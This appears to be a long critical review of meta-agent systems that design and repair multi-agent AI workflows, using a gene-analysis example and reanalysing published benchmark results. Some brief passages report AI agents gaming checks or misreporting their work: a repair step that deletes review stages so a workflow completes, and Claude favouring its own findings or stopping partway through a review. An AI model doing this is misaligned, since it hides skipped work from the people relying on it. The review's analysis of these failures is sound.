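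The second round starts from the new state, where the current subtask is to find the shortest distance to the Moon, and the adapter draws a new workflow for it. Suppose the agents return the average distance instead. The evaluator should reject this and explain why. The planner would then keep the subtask and add the explanation to the state, and the adapter would use it to draw another workflow. After repeated failures, the planner can also add, drop or reorder subtasks. Once the state includes a distance of about 356,000 kilometres, a final round can calculate the answer, roughly 17,000 hours.

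In the biologist's case, the state would record that no gene passed the test, and the next workflow could respond to that. But EvoMAS can only rearrange agents already in its pool, so if none of them can run a gene set analysis, it cannot create an agent that can.

### What EvoMAS achieved

Xu and colleagues tested two pools of agents. The smaller has four agents: one answers from the model's own knowledge, one searches the web, one picks the most common of several answers, and one signals the system to stop. The larger adds an agent that generates varied answers, one that refines an answer, and one that operates a web browser. The tests were the two easier levels of GAIA; Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert questions; and DeepResearcher, a set of research-style questions.

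EvoMAS averaged 65.0% with seven agents and 45.0% with four. MaAS, which picks a workflow for each question but then keeps it, averaged 34.8%, and GPT-4o working alone averaged 29.8%. These percentages come from very few questions. The HLE and DeepResearcher tests had ten each, and every GAIA score is a multiple of one ninth or one fourteenth, which points to 9 and 14 questions. Converted into correct answers, the results look like this:

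| Test | Questions | GPT-4o alone | MaAS | EvoMAS, 4 agents | EvoMAS, 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 1 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| GAIA Level 2 | 14 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| HLE | 10 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| DeepResearcher | 10 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Total | 43 | 12 | 14 | 18 | 27 |

A lead of 13 questions out of 43 is probably not just luck, but the lead on any single test could be. The larger pool of agents gained EvoMAS nine questions, four of them at GAIA Level 2. With only four agents, EvoMAS beat MaAS by four questions overall and lost to it on HLE. Redesigning during the task seems to need a good stock of agents.

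Some of the gain also comes from the running summary. Xu and colleagues added only this summary, with its planner and evaluator, to a fixed workflow, and success rates rose on both GAIA and HLE. Success on held-out GAIA questions also rose as the adapter trained, so learning to choose agents helped too. The two experiments used different models, so they do not show how much of the total gain comes from the summary and how much from the redesign.

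### Repairing a workflow that breaks

EvoMAS generates a new workflow at every stage, whereas MAS² writes one and changes it only if something goes wrong. MAS² has three meta-agents, each a separately trained version of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The generator writes the workflow with blanks for model names, the implementer fills each blank from a list of available models, and the rectifier monitors the run.

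The rectifier steps in when

C(sₜ) > θ or O(sₜ) = failure,

where C is the amount spent so far, θ is the budget and O is the outcome of the latest operation. A crashed program or a failed search counts as a failure. An empty gene list does not, because the statistical test ran correctly. The biologist's surprising result would therefore go unnoticed unless the run also exceeded its budget.

Wang and colleagues write that the rectifier may swap tools, rewrite prompts or restructure the whole workflow. But in their published prompt, they instruct it to change only the lines needed to fix the error and to leave the definitions of the workflow's components alone.

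In one reported repair, a coding workflow had crashed because the step that chooses between candidate programs returned nothing. The rectifier added a check that falls back on the first candidate if the choice is empty. However, the crash happened inside the choosing step, and the check comes after it, so the same error would stop the program before it reached the check. In the other reported repair, two review steps had returned badly formatted output and the workflow had stopped. The rectifier removed both steps from the path, so the workflow could finish, but without the reviews the generator had included. A trigger based on crashes and spending cannot distinguish this from a real repair.

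Removing the rectifier lowered scores by 3.5 points on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and by 6.6 points on MATH. Replacing the trained generator with an untrained one lowered the MBPP score by 6.2 points, and doing the same with the implementer lowered it by 4.8. Wang and colleagues did not report results for an untrained rectifier, so their results show that having a repair step helps, but not whether training it does.

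The abstract of *MAS²* reports gains of up to 19.6% over the best multi-agent systems, but the results show a lead of that size over the average of five single models, on HumanEval. Its lead over the strongest multi-agent rival on each of the seven benchmarks was between 0.4 and 3.9 points. Its lead over a single model was also small when stronger models were available. On MATH, GPT-5-mini alone scored 87.3% for $1.22, while MAS² scored 88.6% for $2.22 when it could use GPT-5-mini and another model. Each correct answer therefore cost about 80% more with MAS².

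### Revising a design without an answer key

Training of this kind needs questions with known answers. Ke, Xu and colleagues (2025) object in *MAS-ZERO* that such questions are often unavailable, and that tuning on them usually produces one design for the whole set. They add that many automatic systems cannot fall back on a single agent when that would work better. On AIME, a difficult US maths contest for school students, several of these systems did little better than one model reasoning step by step.

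MAS-ZERO trains nothing. For each question, it first runs four standard methods: step-by-step reasoning, a vote among several attempts, a debate between agents, and repeated self-correction. This gives four candidate answers and an idea of what the model can do.

The meta-agent then splits the question into subtasks and assigns each a small workflow built from those four methods. After running the design, it reads the intermediate results and the final answer to check for solvability and completeness. A subtask is solvable if its workflow can solve it reliably, and an agent can flag its own subtask as too hard. The subtasks are complete if together they use all the necessary information in the original question. If a subtask looks unsolvable, the meta-agent splits it further or changes its workflow. It keeps each design and critique for the next attempt and makes five attempts in all.

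That leaves nine candidate answers. The meta-agent ranks them by how often each answer appears, removes invalid ones and picks one of the rest. Because the first four remain among the candidates, the system can still choose a single agent's answer over one from an elaborate workflow.

Ke and colleagues report average gains of up to 16.7% over other systems on reasoning and on coding, and up to 5.5% on web-search tasks. They also found that single agents and simple designs sometimes beat complicated ones, which supports their decision to keep the simple answers.

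Like HierFlow, MAS-ZERO could work on the biologist's muscle data without an answer key. Its weakness is that the same language model designs the workflow, reviews it and picks the answer. If the model gets the statistics wrong, all three steps may share the mistake. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback may be imperfect and depends on the underlying model. The lessons also last for only one question, so the designer doesn't improve from one task to the next.

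### Which choice earned the reward

Systems that train on final answers have a different weakness. EvoMAS learns through reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high scores. Its update rule is

∇J ≈ E[U(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log P(Gₜ | sₜ)],

where J is the expected success rate and ∇ stands for the direction in which to adjust the adapter. The same reward U multiplies every term in the sum. If a task takes five rounds and ends with the right answer, all five workflows become more likely, including one that wasted its round. If the answer is wrong, U is zero and the adapter learns nothing, even if four of the rounds went well.

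Over many tasks, useful workflows should appear in successful runs more often than useless ones, so the adapter can still learn. The method fails when success is so rare that every run in a batch scores zero. Xu and colleagues tried to fix this by also rewarding each stage according to the evaluator's verdict. This made no difference at GAIA Level 1 and raised the score at Level 2 from two to four correct answers out of 14. On GAIA Level 3 and a set of hard web-browsing questions, each with only four held-out questions, the adapter solved none without the extra reward and at least one with it.

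They do not use stage rewards by default, because the adapter would then learn to satisfy the evaluator, whose judgements may be biased. Without these frequent rewards, the adapter learns from a signal that is reliable but arrives too rarely.

Another remedy is to try several options from the same point and compare the results. In training, MAS² generates four workflow templates for a question and assigns models to each in two ways. A failed run scores zero, and a successful run scores the average cost of all runs divided by its own cost, so cheaper successes score higher. The value of a choice is the average score of all the runs that used it. Suppose one template succeeds in both versions and another in only one, with each success at average cost. Their values are 1 and 0.5, so training pushes the generator towards the first, and a larger difference would make the push stronger.

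*E³-Orch* (2026) applies the same idea to a system that re-plans as it works. It branches at the orchestrator's decisions, follows the alternatives and compares their performance, their cost and whether their plans are complete enough to run. Comparisons like these show much more clearly which choice mattered, but each requires running the task several times.

### Training the executors as well

MAS², EvoMAS and *E³-Orch* all leave the executors unchanged. In *MetaAgent-X* (2026), researchers at Oregon State University and four other institutions argue that this limits what better design can achieve. A designer can add a critic to the workflow, but a critic that runs on a weak model will miss errors. MetaAgent-X therefore trains the designer and the executors together, using one small model for both roles.

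A failed run may be the fault of the plan or of the agents carrying it out. To separate these causes, the designer writes four workflows for each training question, and the executors run each one four times. The designer learns from each workflow's average score compared with the averages of the other three. The executors learn from each run's score compared with the average of all 16. If one workflow succeeds every time and another succeeds once, the designer learns to prefer the first, while the executors also learn from their one success with the worse plan.

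Training alternates between the roles, with 30 steps for the executors and then 30 for the designer. Updating both at once worked well at first, but the model later collapsed into repeating meaningless text. The researchers compared four versions on maths and coding problems:

| What the training updates | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Designer only | 38.6% | 27.5% |
| Executors only | 39.6% | 30.7% |
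| Both at once | 36.7% | 25.2% |
| Each in turn | 44.8% | 32.0% |

These results support the idea of a ceiling, since training the designer alone did worse than training each role in turn. They also suggest that design was not the main weakness. Training only the executors beat training only the designer, and on code it came within 1.3 points of the full method.

Across six benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter version of MetaAgent-X averaged 38.3%, compared with 27.2% for the same model working alone and 29.1% for a single agent trained by reinforcement learning on the same mixture of problems. The second comparison may favour MetaAgent-X, because its model first learned to imitate successful workflows and solutions from DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, and the single agent does not seem to have had this help. The imitation had already raised the average to 32.2% before reinforcement learning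 began. The headline gain of 21.7 points is over the untrained single agent on the 2024 AIME problems, where MaAS scored 45.8% and MetaAgent-X scored 40.0%.

The designer chose simpler workflows after reinforcement learning. Before training, it gave 44% of the 2024 AIME problems to several parallel agents and a judge that chose between their answers. Afterwards it did this for 11%, and used one solver and one critic for 70%. On APPS, a coding benchmark, it used a single agent for more than half of the problems. However, it chooses one workflow per question and does not change it during the run.

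Training the executors is not always possible, because a laboratory that rents a commercial model can usually change the prompts but not the model's internal settings. *DynaFlow* (2026) is closer to that situation because it trains only the main agent, which learns to decide when to call on other agents and how to connect them. The main agent sees the results of one workflow before it decides what to do next.

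### Revising the design procedure itself

A meta-agent can also improve by rewriting the procedures it works from, without any change to its underlying model. In *RSIFlow* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a meta-agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol improves a much smaller task agent over five rounds. In each round, the task agent attempts 600 training tasks. The meta-agent looks at what went wrong and chooses whether to retrain the task agent's model, change the instructions and code around it, or guide it in correcting its current answers.

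A change to the task agent has to meet two conditions. It must run without breaking any of the set constraints, and it must score higher than the existing version on the same 600 tasks:

ΔJ = J(new) − J(old) > 0.

Testing both versions on the same tasks makes the comparison fairer, but any gain above zero is enough for a change to pass. If the score is the number of tasks solved, a change that solves 40 new tasks but fails 39 that the old version solved would pass. The meta-agent also gets two attempts per round. If neither attempt made a real difference and only luck separated the scores, at least one would still beat the old version about two times in three, because each of the three versions would be equally likely to score highest.

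The meta-agent changes its own procedures by a different process. After each round, it writes down what it has learned as "skills". For each skill, it records when the skill applies, what to do, what to leave alone, what effect to expect, and which cases support or contradict it, including failed attempts. It can add skills, attach new evidence to existing ones, revise them or merge them. The published algorithm does not test whether the revised procedures lead to better designs before the meta-agent starts using them, so the meta-agent is held to a looser standard than the task agent it redesigns.

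In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues gave five successive versions of the meta-agent the same original task agent to improve. That agent scored 48.3% on coding. The first meta-agent left the score unchanged, the second lowered it to 46.3% and the fifth raised it to 68.9%. The first and fifth both changed the instructions and code, so the gain came from making better changes of the same kind. The revisions to the meta-agent helped in the end, but nothing in the procedure would have caught the one that lowered the coding score.

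With a 4-billion-parameter task agent, RSIFlow averaged 51.2% on six benchmarks, against 45.2% for the best rival. Some of this lead comes from the last round, which lets the task agent revise each test answer once after feedback such as a formatting error; the score before that round was 47.1%. Preventing the meta-agent from revising its procedures lowered the average by 5.7 points. Zhang and colleagues say the stability of these revisions still needs study.

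### From questions to experiments

All of these systems got their results on tasks that a computer can repeat quickly, mostly maths, coding, tool use and looking things up. MetaAgent-X trains on eight questions at a time and runs 16 workflows for each, or 128 runs per step and 3,840 in one 30-step stage. That is routine for maths problems, but if each run were a two-day laboratory experiment, a single stage would need about 21 years of laboratory time. A research group would have to train the designer on simulations or past data and hope that what it learned carried over to real experiments.

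Some evidence suggests that trained designers cope with change. MAS² could use models that were not part of its training, and RSIFlow improved on test sets different from those it trained on, though of the same general kinds. Neither result involves a change as large as moving from answering questions to running experiments. Xu and colleagues themselves call for tests on longer tasks and a wider range of tools.

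A laboratory step may also be impossible to repeat. MAS-ZERO can make five complete attempts at a maths problem and lose only time and money, but an experiment may use up the muscle tissue on the first attempt, and redesigning the workflow will not replace it. Before running a step in this kind of work, a meta-agent has to decide whether the step can be safely repeated, and none of these benchmarks tests that.

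The benchmarks also teach a habit of retrying after an empty result, which could do harm in research. Nearly every benchmark question has an answer, so an empty result usually means that something went wrong. In the biologist's case, an evaluator that treats "find the genes that differ" as unfinished until it sees some genes would keep requesting new workflows, probably until one produced a false positive.

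## The case for assembling workflows from existing, checked components

Scored search and training both need a supply of tasks with known answers, which few research groups have, but most groups do have good software. Biologists, for example, have spent decades building and testing programs that compare gene activity, and a meta-agent that invents its own comparison step makes no use of that work. *AGENTCO-OP* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a meta-agent should instead find components experts have already built, connect them, and check what passes between them.

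The first argument is that there is no agreed way to score the interpretation of a gene list. One list can support several plausible readings, depending on the tissue, the disease, the database and the statistical threshold. Biologists weigh statistical significance, known marker genes and plausibility together. Even Mimosa needs some score to decide which of its edits to keep.

Shen and colleagues also argue that many of the specialised agents a scientist needs already exist but cannot work together. These agents depend on conflicting software libraries, expect different inputs and write results in different formats. On this view, much of the remaining work is connecting them.

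The usual way to make such connections safely is with a contract. It states what a step must receive and deliver, in a form that a program can check. In the biologist's workflow, a contract could require the loading step to deliver 40 samples, a group label for each and no negative values. If the labels were missing, the workflow would stop before the comparison began.

### How AgentCo-op builds a workflow

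AgentCo-op takes a task specification x = (g, c, r, Ω), where g is the goal, c is the context, r lists constraints such as the budget and output format, and Ω holds any datasets, papers or links to code that the user supplies. From this it produces a workflow W = (R, G, φ, Π), where R is a set of roles, G is the graph connecting them, φ attaches components from the library to each role, and Π sets the rules for messages between roles.

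In the planning stage, AgentCo-op splits the goal into smaller goals and lists what it needs to look up. It then searches its libraries for papers and documentation that show how other people have divided up similar problems, and for written procedures and tools to carry out each part. If the user has linked to a code repository, AgentCo-op also reads the repository's instructions and examples.

Next, AgentCo-op draws the graph, placing steps that depend on earlier results in sequence and independent steps in parallel. For each role, it ranks the available procedures and tools by how well they fit the role's description and its input and output data types, then attaches the best matches.

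AgentCo-op puts each outside program in a container, a sealed package that holds the program and the exact libraries it needs. It drafts the instructions for building the container and, if the build fails, reads the error log and tries again. It then runs the program's own tests or examples. Using containers allows one workflow to include two agents that need incompatible versions of the same library, although running imported code brings safety risks.

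The handoffs are typed, meaning each has a declared format. Every message names its sender and receiver, summarises the content and gives the location of any data file. A component called a broker checks the file against the declared format before the next step can use it.

While the workflow runs, a reviewer collects warning signals: low confidence from a model judge, failed tests, tool errors, high spending, or data in the wrong format. If a signal crosses its threshold, the reviewer applies the first repair policy that fits from a list ordered by priority. It might reformat an output, switch to another service, or add a second solver when code keeps failing its tests. Local repair ends when the checks pass, the repair budget runs out, or the system reaches its maximum number of rounds. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a workflow repaired this way may still be worse than one organised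 differently from the start.

### The developing heart

The fullest test of AgentCo-op involved fibroblasts, cells that make connective tissue, in the developing human heart. The atrioventricular (AV) node relays the electrical signal from the heart's upper chambers, the atria, to its lower ones. Shen and colleagues asked whether atrial fibroblasts in and around this node run a different genetic programme from those elsewhere in the atria.

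The data came from MERFISH, a method that measures a preselected panel of genes in individual cells and records each cell's location in the tissue. The dataset covered 228,635 cells and 238 genes. The researchers supplied links to two agents: TissueAgent, which analyses spatial data, and GeneAgent, which interprets sets of genes and checks its own statements against biological databases. AgentCo-op therefore only had to connect the right components, not find them. The test was also easier than connecting two programs from unrelated groups, because TissueAgent comes from the same laboratory as AgentCo-op.

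AgentCo-op built the containers and arranged the agents in sequence. TissueAgent selected 576 target cells from the AV region and 5,685 control cells from the left and right atria. It adjusted for the total genetic material detected in each cell, then compared the groups one gene at a time. For this it used Welch's test, which compares two averages without assuming that both groups vary equally. After correcting for 238 tests, it found 53 genes that were more active in the target cells.

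The broker checked this table and turned it into a structured list for GeneAgent without losing any genes. GeneAgent sorted the genes by function, without repeating the statistics, and found, for example, that TBX3, HCN4 and six others were associated with the development of the AV region and the heart's conduction system. A final agent combined the two sets of results and concluded that the target cells were in a specialised state linked to the conduction system, and were not just ordinary atrial connective tissue.

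All six genes that Shen and colleagues used as a sanity check appeared among the 53. When they repeated the comparison with the Mann–Whitney test, which uses ranks instead of averages, they got 46 genes. GeneAgent listed the databases it had used to verify its interpretation. Shen and colleagues report no review by an outside heart specialist, and say that the biological conclusions need expert review and, where appropriate, confirmation by a different method.

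The sanity check is weaker than it looks. Three of its six genes, DES, MYH6 and MYH7, are typical of heart muscle, and according to the workflow's own final report, such signals might come from muscle cells next to the fibroblasts. One would expect to find these genes if the fibroblasts were special, but also if the measurements had picked up the nearby muscle cells.

A gene panel designed for studying the heart will contain many heart genes, so even a random selection from it may look like a programme of heart development. To allow for this, GeneAgent would need to know the 238 genes that could have made the list, but Shen and colleagues describe the handoff as containing the 53 genes on the list.

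The case shows that AgentCo-op can make two separately packaged agents work together and record what passed between them. The evidence for its biological conclusion is much weaker.

### Blood cells and benchmarks

In a second case, AgentCo-op connected two widely used programs in parallel to find marker genes for immune cell types in human blood. Seurat analysed which genes were active, and Signac analysed which stretches of DNA were accessible. The workflow then compared the markers they found with two published databases.

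On one of the databases, precision, the share of proposed markers that the database confirms, was 0.195 for Seurat, 0.110 for Signac and 0.303 for markers that both programs proposed. Recall, the share of the database's markers that the workflow found, also rose, from 0.102 with Seurat alone to 0.124 for markers that either program proposed. But adding one list to another can never lower recall, so only the precision result is evidence that combining the programs helped.

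AgentCo-op also had to repair a real failure in this case. It was meant to label the cells using one reference dataset, but that step did not finish on the computer. It switched to a different program and reference dataset, which changed the cell categories used in the rest of the analysis. Shen and colleagues disclose the change, but a user who saw only the final precision figures would not know that the repair had altered what those figures measured.

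AgentCo-op averaged 80.6 on the six benchmarks that AFlow used, with GPT-4o-mini throughout, and had the best score on four. AFlow's published average is 80.3, but it used a stronger model to design the workflows. When Shen and colleagues reran AFlow with GPT-4o-mini both designing and running the workflows, it averaged 74.3. That rerun may not be reliable, since they report AFlow's HotpotQA score as 71.4 in one comparison and 20.0 in another.

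These benchmarks are a weak test of the value of expert components. Removing local repair lowered AgentCo-op's average to 79.8, and also removing its library of skills and tools lowered it only slightly further, to 78.9. Shen and colleagues reasonably argue that school maths and short coding problems do not need specialised tools. The argument for a component library therefore rests mainly on the two biology cases.

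In another test, AgentCo-op started from a workflow that AFlow had found for MBPP. That workflow scored 78.2 on its own and 87.5 after AgentCo-op added components and repair. But AgentCo-op scored 87.1 when it started from scratch, so the earlier search added only 0.4 points.

### Contracts for agents that do not exist yet

*Meta-Agent* (Xu and Tai, 2026) also relies on checked handoffs, but its system, also called Meta-Agent, writes new agents for each kind of task. The system first plans a graph of agents, giving each one a role, a set of tools and a contract. The contract lists the fields the agent must receive and deliver, examples of how it should behave, and things it must never produce.

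For competition maths, Meta-Agent planned a classifier, a solver, a verifier and a formatter. The classifier had to assign each problem to one of seven subjects and restate it clearly, and its contract forbade it to give an answer. The verifier could approve a solution only if every step had a justification.

Meta-Agent then searches the web for material that each agent needs, writes the agents' prompts and code, and checks them before the workflow runs. A mechanical check tests whether the code has the right structure and starts without an error. A language model also simulates each agent on sample inputs and judges whether its output would satisfy the contract. If the agent departs from its specification, Meta-Agent rewrites the code. If the agent lacks necessary knowledge, Meta-Agent searches again, and if the contract is at fault, the planner revises the design.

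In the maths example, the classifier failed this check three times, the maximum number of attempts. On the first attempt, its instructions told it to solve the problems, and they still did on the third. Xu and Tai present this as evidence that the check can detect an agent with a confused role. It also shows that detecting a fault is easier than fixing it. Their example of the finished system nevertheless includes a working classifier, though they give no record of a version that passed the check.

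Checks continue while the system runs, and Meta-Agent sorts each failure into one of three levels. Suppose a task asks for a function that tests whether any two numbers are closer together than a threshold. One agent analyses the wording, another plans the method and a third writes the code. The code might wrongly use "less than or equal to" instead of "less than".

- If the analyst recorded the rule correctly and the coder ignored it, the error is local, and the coder tries again.
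- An upstream error means that the analyst never recorded the rule. Meta-Agent reruns the analyst with feedback, and then the coder.
- If no agent in the plan could have fixed the problem, the error is structural, and Meta-Agent redesigns that part of the graph.

Small mistakes therefore take little effort to fix if the system diagnoses them correctly. Xu and Tai report final scores but not how often the system assigned an error to the correct level.

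With GPT-4o-mini, Meta-Agent beat AFlow on five of six benchmarks, and its average score across all six was 2.4 points higher (82.7 against 80.3). Most of that lead came from MATH, where it scored 13.4 points higher. On the other five benchmarks its average lead was under 0.2 points, because it trailed by 4 points on HotpotQA, which almost cancelled its small leads on the other four. Each Meta-Agent score comes from a single run, and the AFlow scores come from AFlow's own paper, so the small differences mean little.

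The ablations, which remove one part of the system at a time, cover only DROP, the reading test:

| Version | DROP score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 82.7 |
| No analysis of the request | 80.3 |
| No planning | 79.2 |
| No web research | 77.2 |
| No verification | 75.6 |

Verification mattered most. Without it, the generated system scored below the 78.5 that GPT-4o-mini reached alone when told to reason step by step. Removing runtime checks and repair from AgentCo-op, however, left its DROP score almost unchanged. The comparison is loose because the two experiments removed different kinds of check, but newly written agents may need more checking than established ones. That would be a reason to reuse components where they exist.

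Building the agents also takes time. The stages that Xu and Tai timed for the maths system add up to 19 minutes, including checks on only one of its four agents. They concede that systems designed by experts may still perform better in some cases, because experts know more about the field and can build that knowledge into the structure.

### A monitor that uses no language model

A language model that checks another model's work may miss the same errors. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes ADP-MA, an IBM system that uses fixed rules for part of this checking. An Orchestrator studies the data and the request, and an Architect designs the workflow and creates agents that write the code for each step. A Monitor then checks every step against thresholds. The Monitor doesn't call a language model, so it adds almost no overhead and always gives the same result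 for the same numbers.

| What the Monitor measures | Warning | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Rows lost in a step | 30% | 90% |
| Growth in the number of rows | 500% | – |
| Rise in the share of missing values | 20 points | – |
| Rewrites of the step's code | 2 | 4 |
| Running time of an agent | 60 seconds | 300 seconds |
| Spending, as a share of the budget | 80% | 100% |

Depending on the result, the Monitor can let the workflow continue, pause it, stop it, issue a warning or trigger another attempt. ADP-MA also tests each step on 10 rows, then 100, then 1,000, before running it on the full data, so it can catch many errors with little computation.

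One task was to average a measure of geomagnetic activity across three files of 8,760 hourly readings. The files had no column headings, and the agent's code treated the first row of data as headings. When it joined the files on these false headings, the number of rows grew 260-fold. The code did not crash, and the resulting table looked normal. The Monitor detected the growth on the 100-row sample. The Architect then redesigned the step with instructions for files without headings, and the next attempt passed.

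The rules missed a different fault in the same set of tasks. Scientific files often mark a missing reading with an impossible number such as 9999.99. Code that treats this number as a real measurement loses no rows and creates no blanks, but if 99 readings equal 3 and the hundredth is 9999.99, the average becomes about 103. Such values went unnoticed and spoiled 18 runs, until Khurana analysed the failures and added a cleaning step to the template for all generated code. A contract that set a valid range for each column could have caught them, but somebody would have had to specify the ranges.

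Under the same rules, the Monitor would flag an empty gene list from the biologist's data as critical, because it is a 100% loss of rows, whereas the repair trigger in MAS² would miss it. But the Monitor would also flag a good result of 200 genes out of 20,000 as critical, because that is a 99% loss. Khurana tuned the thresholds on 30 development tasks and notes that new fields may need different ones.

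ADP-MA, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 44.8% of the 105 scientific data tasks in KramaBench. The best published single-agent baseline solved 22.1%, but a system that simply ran Claude 3.7 in a long loop solved 50.0%. Khurana did not test ADP-MA without the Monitor, so the geomagnetic case is the main evidence that the Monitor helps.

Another kind of check lowered ADP-MA's score on 100 database queries. The system solved 68% without its plan critic, a language model, and 61% with it. The critic kept flagging unlikely problems, such as empty results, and the rewrites it prompted introduced new errors.

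Contracts also have drawbacks. ADP-MA requires generated code to follow a set format, and on KramaBench GPT-4o broke this rule so often that 40% of its runs crashed. A contract may also give the next agent too little information. In a small test, agents that received only their contracts failed all three of the more complex tasks, while agents that also received the results of earlier steps solved two of them.

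### Coordination written as code

Commercial products now use a similar division of labour. In October 2026 GitHub released a public preview of dynamic workflows for Copilot, its coding assistant. GitHub's *Dynamic workflows in Copilot CLI and the Copilot app* (2026) describes a dynamic workflow as a program that fixes the order of steps, when to call an agent and what to do with the result. The agents handle only the parts that need judgement. The workflow can run agents in parallel, pass structured results between stages, and pause for a person to review them.

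A developer can write this program or ask Copilot to write it. Even when Copilot designs the workflow, the finished workflow runs the same way each time. Despite their name, "dynamic" workflows are therefore more predictable than workflows in which an agent coordinates the others as it goes.

Sizikov (2026), in *Dynamic Workflows*, asked Copilot to turn an existing set of customer-support agents into such a program. Copilot produced one file with the contracts and another with the steps, which translate the message, assess the customer's mood, and pass the message to the right agent for a reply. If the mood step returns nothing, the code sets the mood to "Neutral" and continues. An angry customer would then get a reply meant for a routine enquiry, even though every field held a permitted value. The code marks the result as "degraded", but this helps only if somebody checks for the mark.

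Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gained a feature with the same name in May 2026. With this feature, Claude normally writes a new script for each task, and the user can read it before it runs. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) explains why it helps to move the plan from the conversation into code. During long tasks, Claude sometimes stops early, such as after 35 of 50 items in a security review. It also tends to favour its own findings when asked to check them, and it can gradually lose track of the original goal. A script can loop through all 50 items and send each finding to a separate agent for checking. The article also warns that workflows may use far more computation and that most ordinary coding tasks don't need them.

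Contracts are optional in these scripts. If a script specifies a format for an agent's output, the software first checks the specification for contradictions. According to Anthropic, it then gives the agent up to five attempts to produce valid output before reporting a failure. Output that passes has the required format, but its content may still be wrong.

### A handoff that passes every check

Suppose the biologist now measures 1,000 individual muscle cells from each of six people, three with the disease and three without. The contract for the loading step requires 6,000 rows, a person and a group for each cell, and a non-negative number for every gene. Each person must belong to exactly one group, and no values can be missing. The table meets all these requirements.

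The comparison agent runs Welch's test on each gene. It returns a difference and a corrected p-value for every gene tested, as its own contract requires. No rows disappear, the cost is low and nothing crashes.

One gene's average activity is 5.9, 5.3 and 5.0 in the three people with the disease, and 5.4, 4.9 and 4.7 in the three without it. The group averages are 5.4 and 5.0, a difference of 0.4. Cells from the same person also vary, with a standard deviation of 2.

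The agent treats the cells as 6,000 independent observations. The variance among cells is about 4.1 in each group, so the standard error of the difference is

√(4.1/3,000 + 4.1/3,000) ≈ 0.052.

The difference is nearly eight times its standard error, with a p-value below one in a trillion. The result looks overwhelming even after correction for 20,000 genes.

But the biologist wants to know about people with the disease, and the study includes only three of them. The variance between people's averages is 0.21 in one group and 0.13 in the other, which gives a standard error of

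√(0.21/3 + 0.13/3) ≈ 0.34.

The difference is now only 1.2 times its standard error, with a p-value of about 0.3. Any two groups of three people could easily differ this much by chance. Measuring another 10,000 cells from each person would make the first p-value even smaller and leave the second almost unchanged.

The interpretation agent would receive a correctly formatted list containing many such genes and write a convincing account of them. Each component works as intended, including Welch's test, which is sound for independent observations. The error is in using this test on this data, and the contract does not cover whether the two match.

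The heart analysis has a similar weakness. Its 576 target cells came from two tissue samples and its 5,685 control cells from three, but both the Welch and the Mann–Whitney tests treated each cell as an independent observation. Some of the 53 genes may therefore reflect differences between samples. Agreement between the two tests does not rule this out, because both make the same assumption.

A better contract could catch this particular mistake by requiring every table to name its independent unit, here the person, and every test to report its degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information behind it. A program could then reject a test that reports about 6,000 degrees of freedom when six people allow at most four. Somebody has to know about the problem to write that rule, and a statistician who knew would have chosen the right test anyway. But the statistician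 would need to write the rule only once, and every later workflow that used the component would include the check.

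## The case for a single agent, and the comparisons that test it

Many of the systems described so far run the same language model at every step. The biologist's loading, comparison and interpretation agents could all be GPT-4o-mini with different prompts and tools. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* argues that one agent can then play all the roles in turn, within a single conversation, and do about as well for less money.

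The single agent still follows the workflow of loading, comparing and then interpreting, and a person or a meta-agent still has to choose those steps. The argument is only that the steps don't need separate agents.

### One agent playing every role

The paper calls a workflow homogeneous if all its agents share one base model, b. Running the workflow produces a transcript, which records every message and tool result in order. At step t, the workflow picks an agent and gives the model that agent's prompt p and the history so far, hₜ₋₁. The reply is a random draw from

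b(· | p, hₜ₋₁),

which is the probability of each possible reply given that prompt and that history. If the agent calls a tool, the result also joins the history.

Now suppose that a single agent keeps one history and switches to the right prompt at each step. The paper's central proposition is that its transcripts have the same probabilities as those of the separate agents, under three conditions:

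- A tool always gives the same result for the same input.
- The choice of the next role depends only on the visible history and the tool results.
- The model picks its words by a fixed rule, such as always taking the likeliest one, or both systems use the same random numbers.

The proof is by induction. Both systems start from the same task. If their histories match before a step, they choose the same role and give the same model the same prompt and history, so the replies have the same probabilities. Any tool then returns the same result, so the histories still match after that step and after every later one.

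This works because the proposition assumes that every agent reads the whole history, but agents in real workflows often read only part of it. If a contract passes the interpretation agent only a gene list, a single agent that also remembers the loading and the statistics has different input, and the proposition no longer guarantees the same output. Akhbari's definition of an agent requires a private memory, so under that definition the proposition covers workflows of modules, not agents.

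### The saving from stored computation

A language model has to process all of its input before it can reply. For each token, it computes sets of numbers called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens. A KV cache stores these numbers so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. Agents with separate conversations usually repeat this work for any text they share, while a single agent does it once.

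If Lₜ is the length of the text visible at step t, ΔLₜ is the part added since the previous step, and gₜ is the cost of writing the reply, the two costs are roughly proportional to

separate agents: Σₜ (Lₜ + gₜ)

one agent: Σₜ (ΔLₜ + gₜ).

Suppose the biologist's request takes up 1,000 tokens and each step adds 500. Three separate agents that each read the request and all earlier steps process 1,000 + 1,500 + 2,000 = 4,500 tokens. A single agent processes 1,000 + 500 + 500 = 2,000. Both designs write the same number of tokens, so the saving matters most when agents read a lot and write little.

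### What happened on the benchmarks

The paper also introduces OneFlow, a meta-agent that searches for workflows suited to a single agent. Its search resembles AFlow's but uses two designer models. The first proposes bold changes to improve accuracy. The second reviews each proposal, compares it with the best workflows so far and tries to make it cheaper. Like MaAS, OneFlow weighs performance against cost when choosing the final workflow.

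The paper compares the two ways of running a workflow on the six benchmarks that AFlow used, with GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model. The costs below cover running all the test questions but not the search, whose cost must still be offset by the workflow's benefits.

| Method | Average score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning | 75.3 | – |
| AFlow's workflows, separate agents | 78.9 | $6.28 |
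| AFlow's workflows, one agent | 77.7 | $4.09 |
| OneFlow's workflows, separate agents | 79.0 | $2.14 |
| OneFlow's workflows, one agent | 79.4 | $1.71 |

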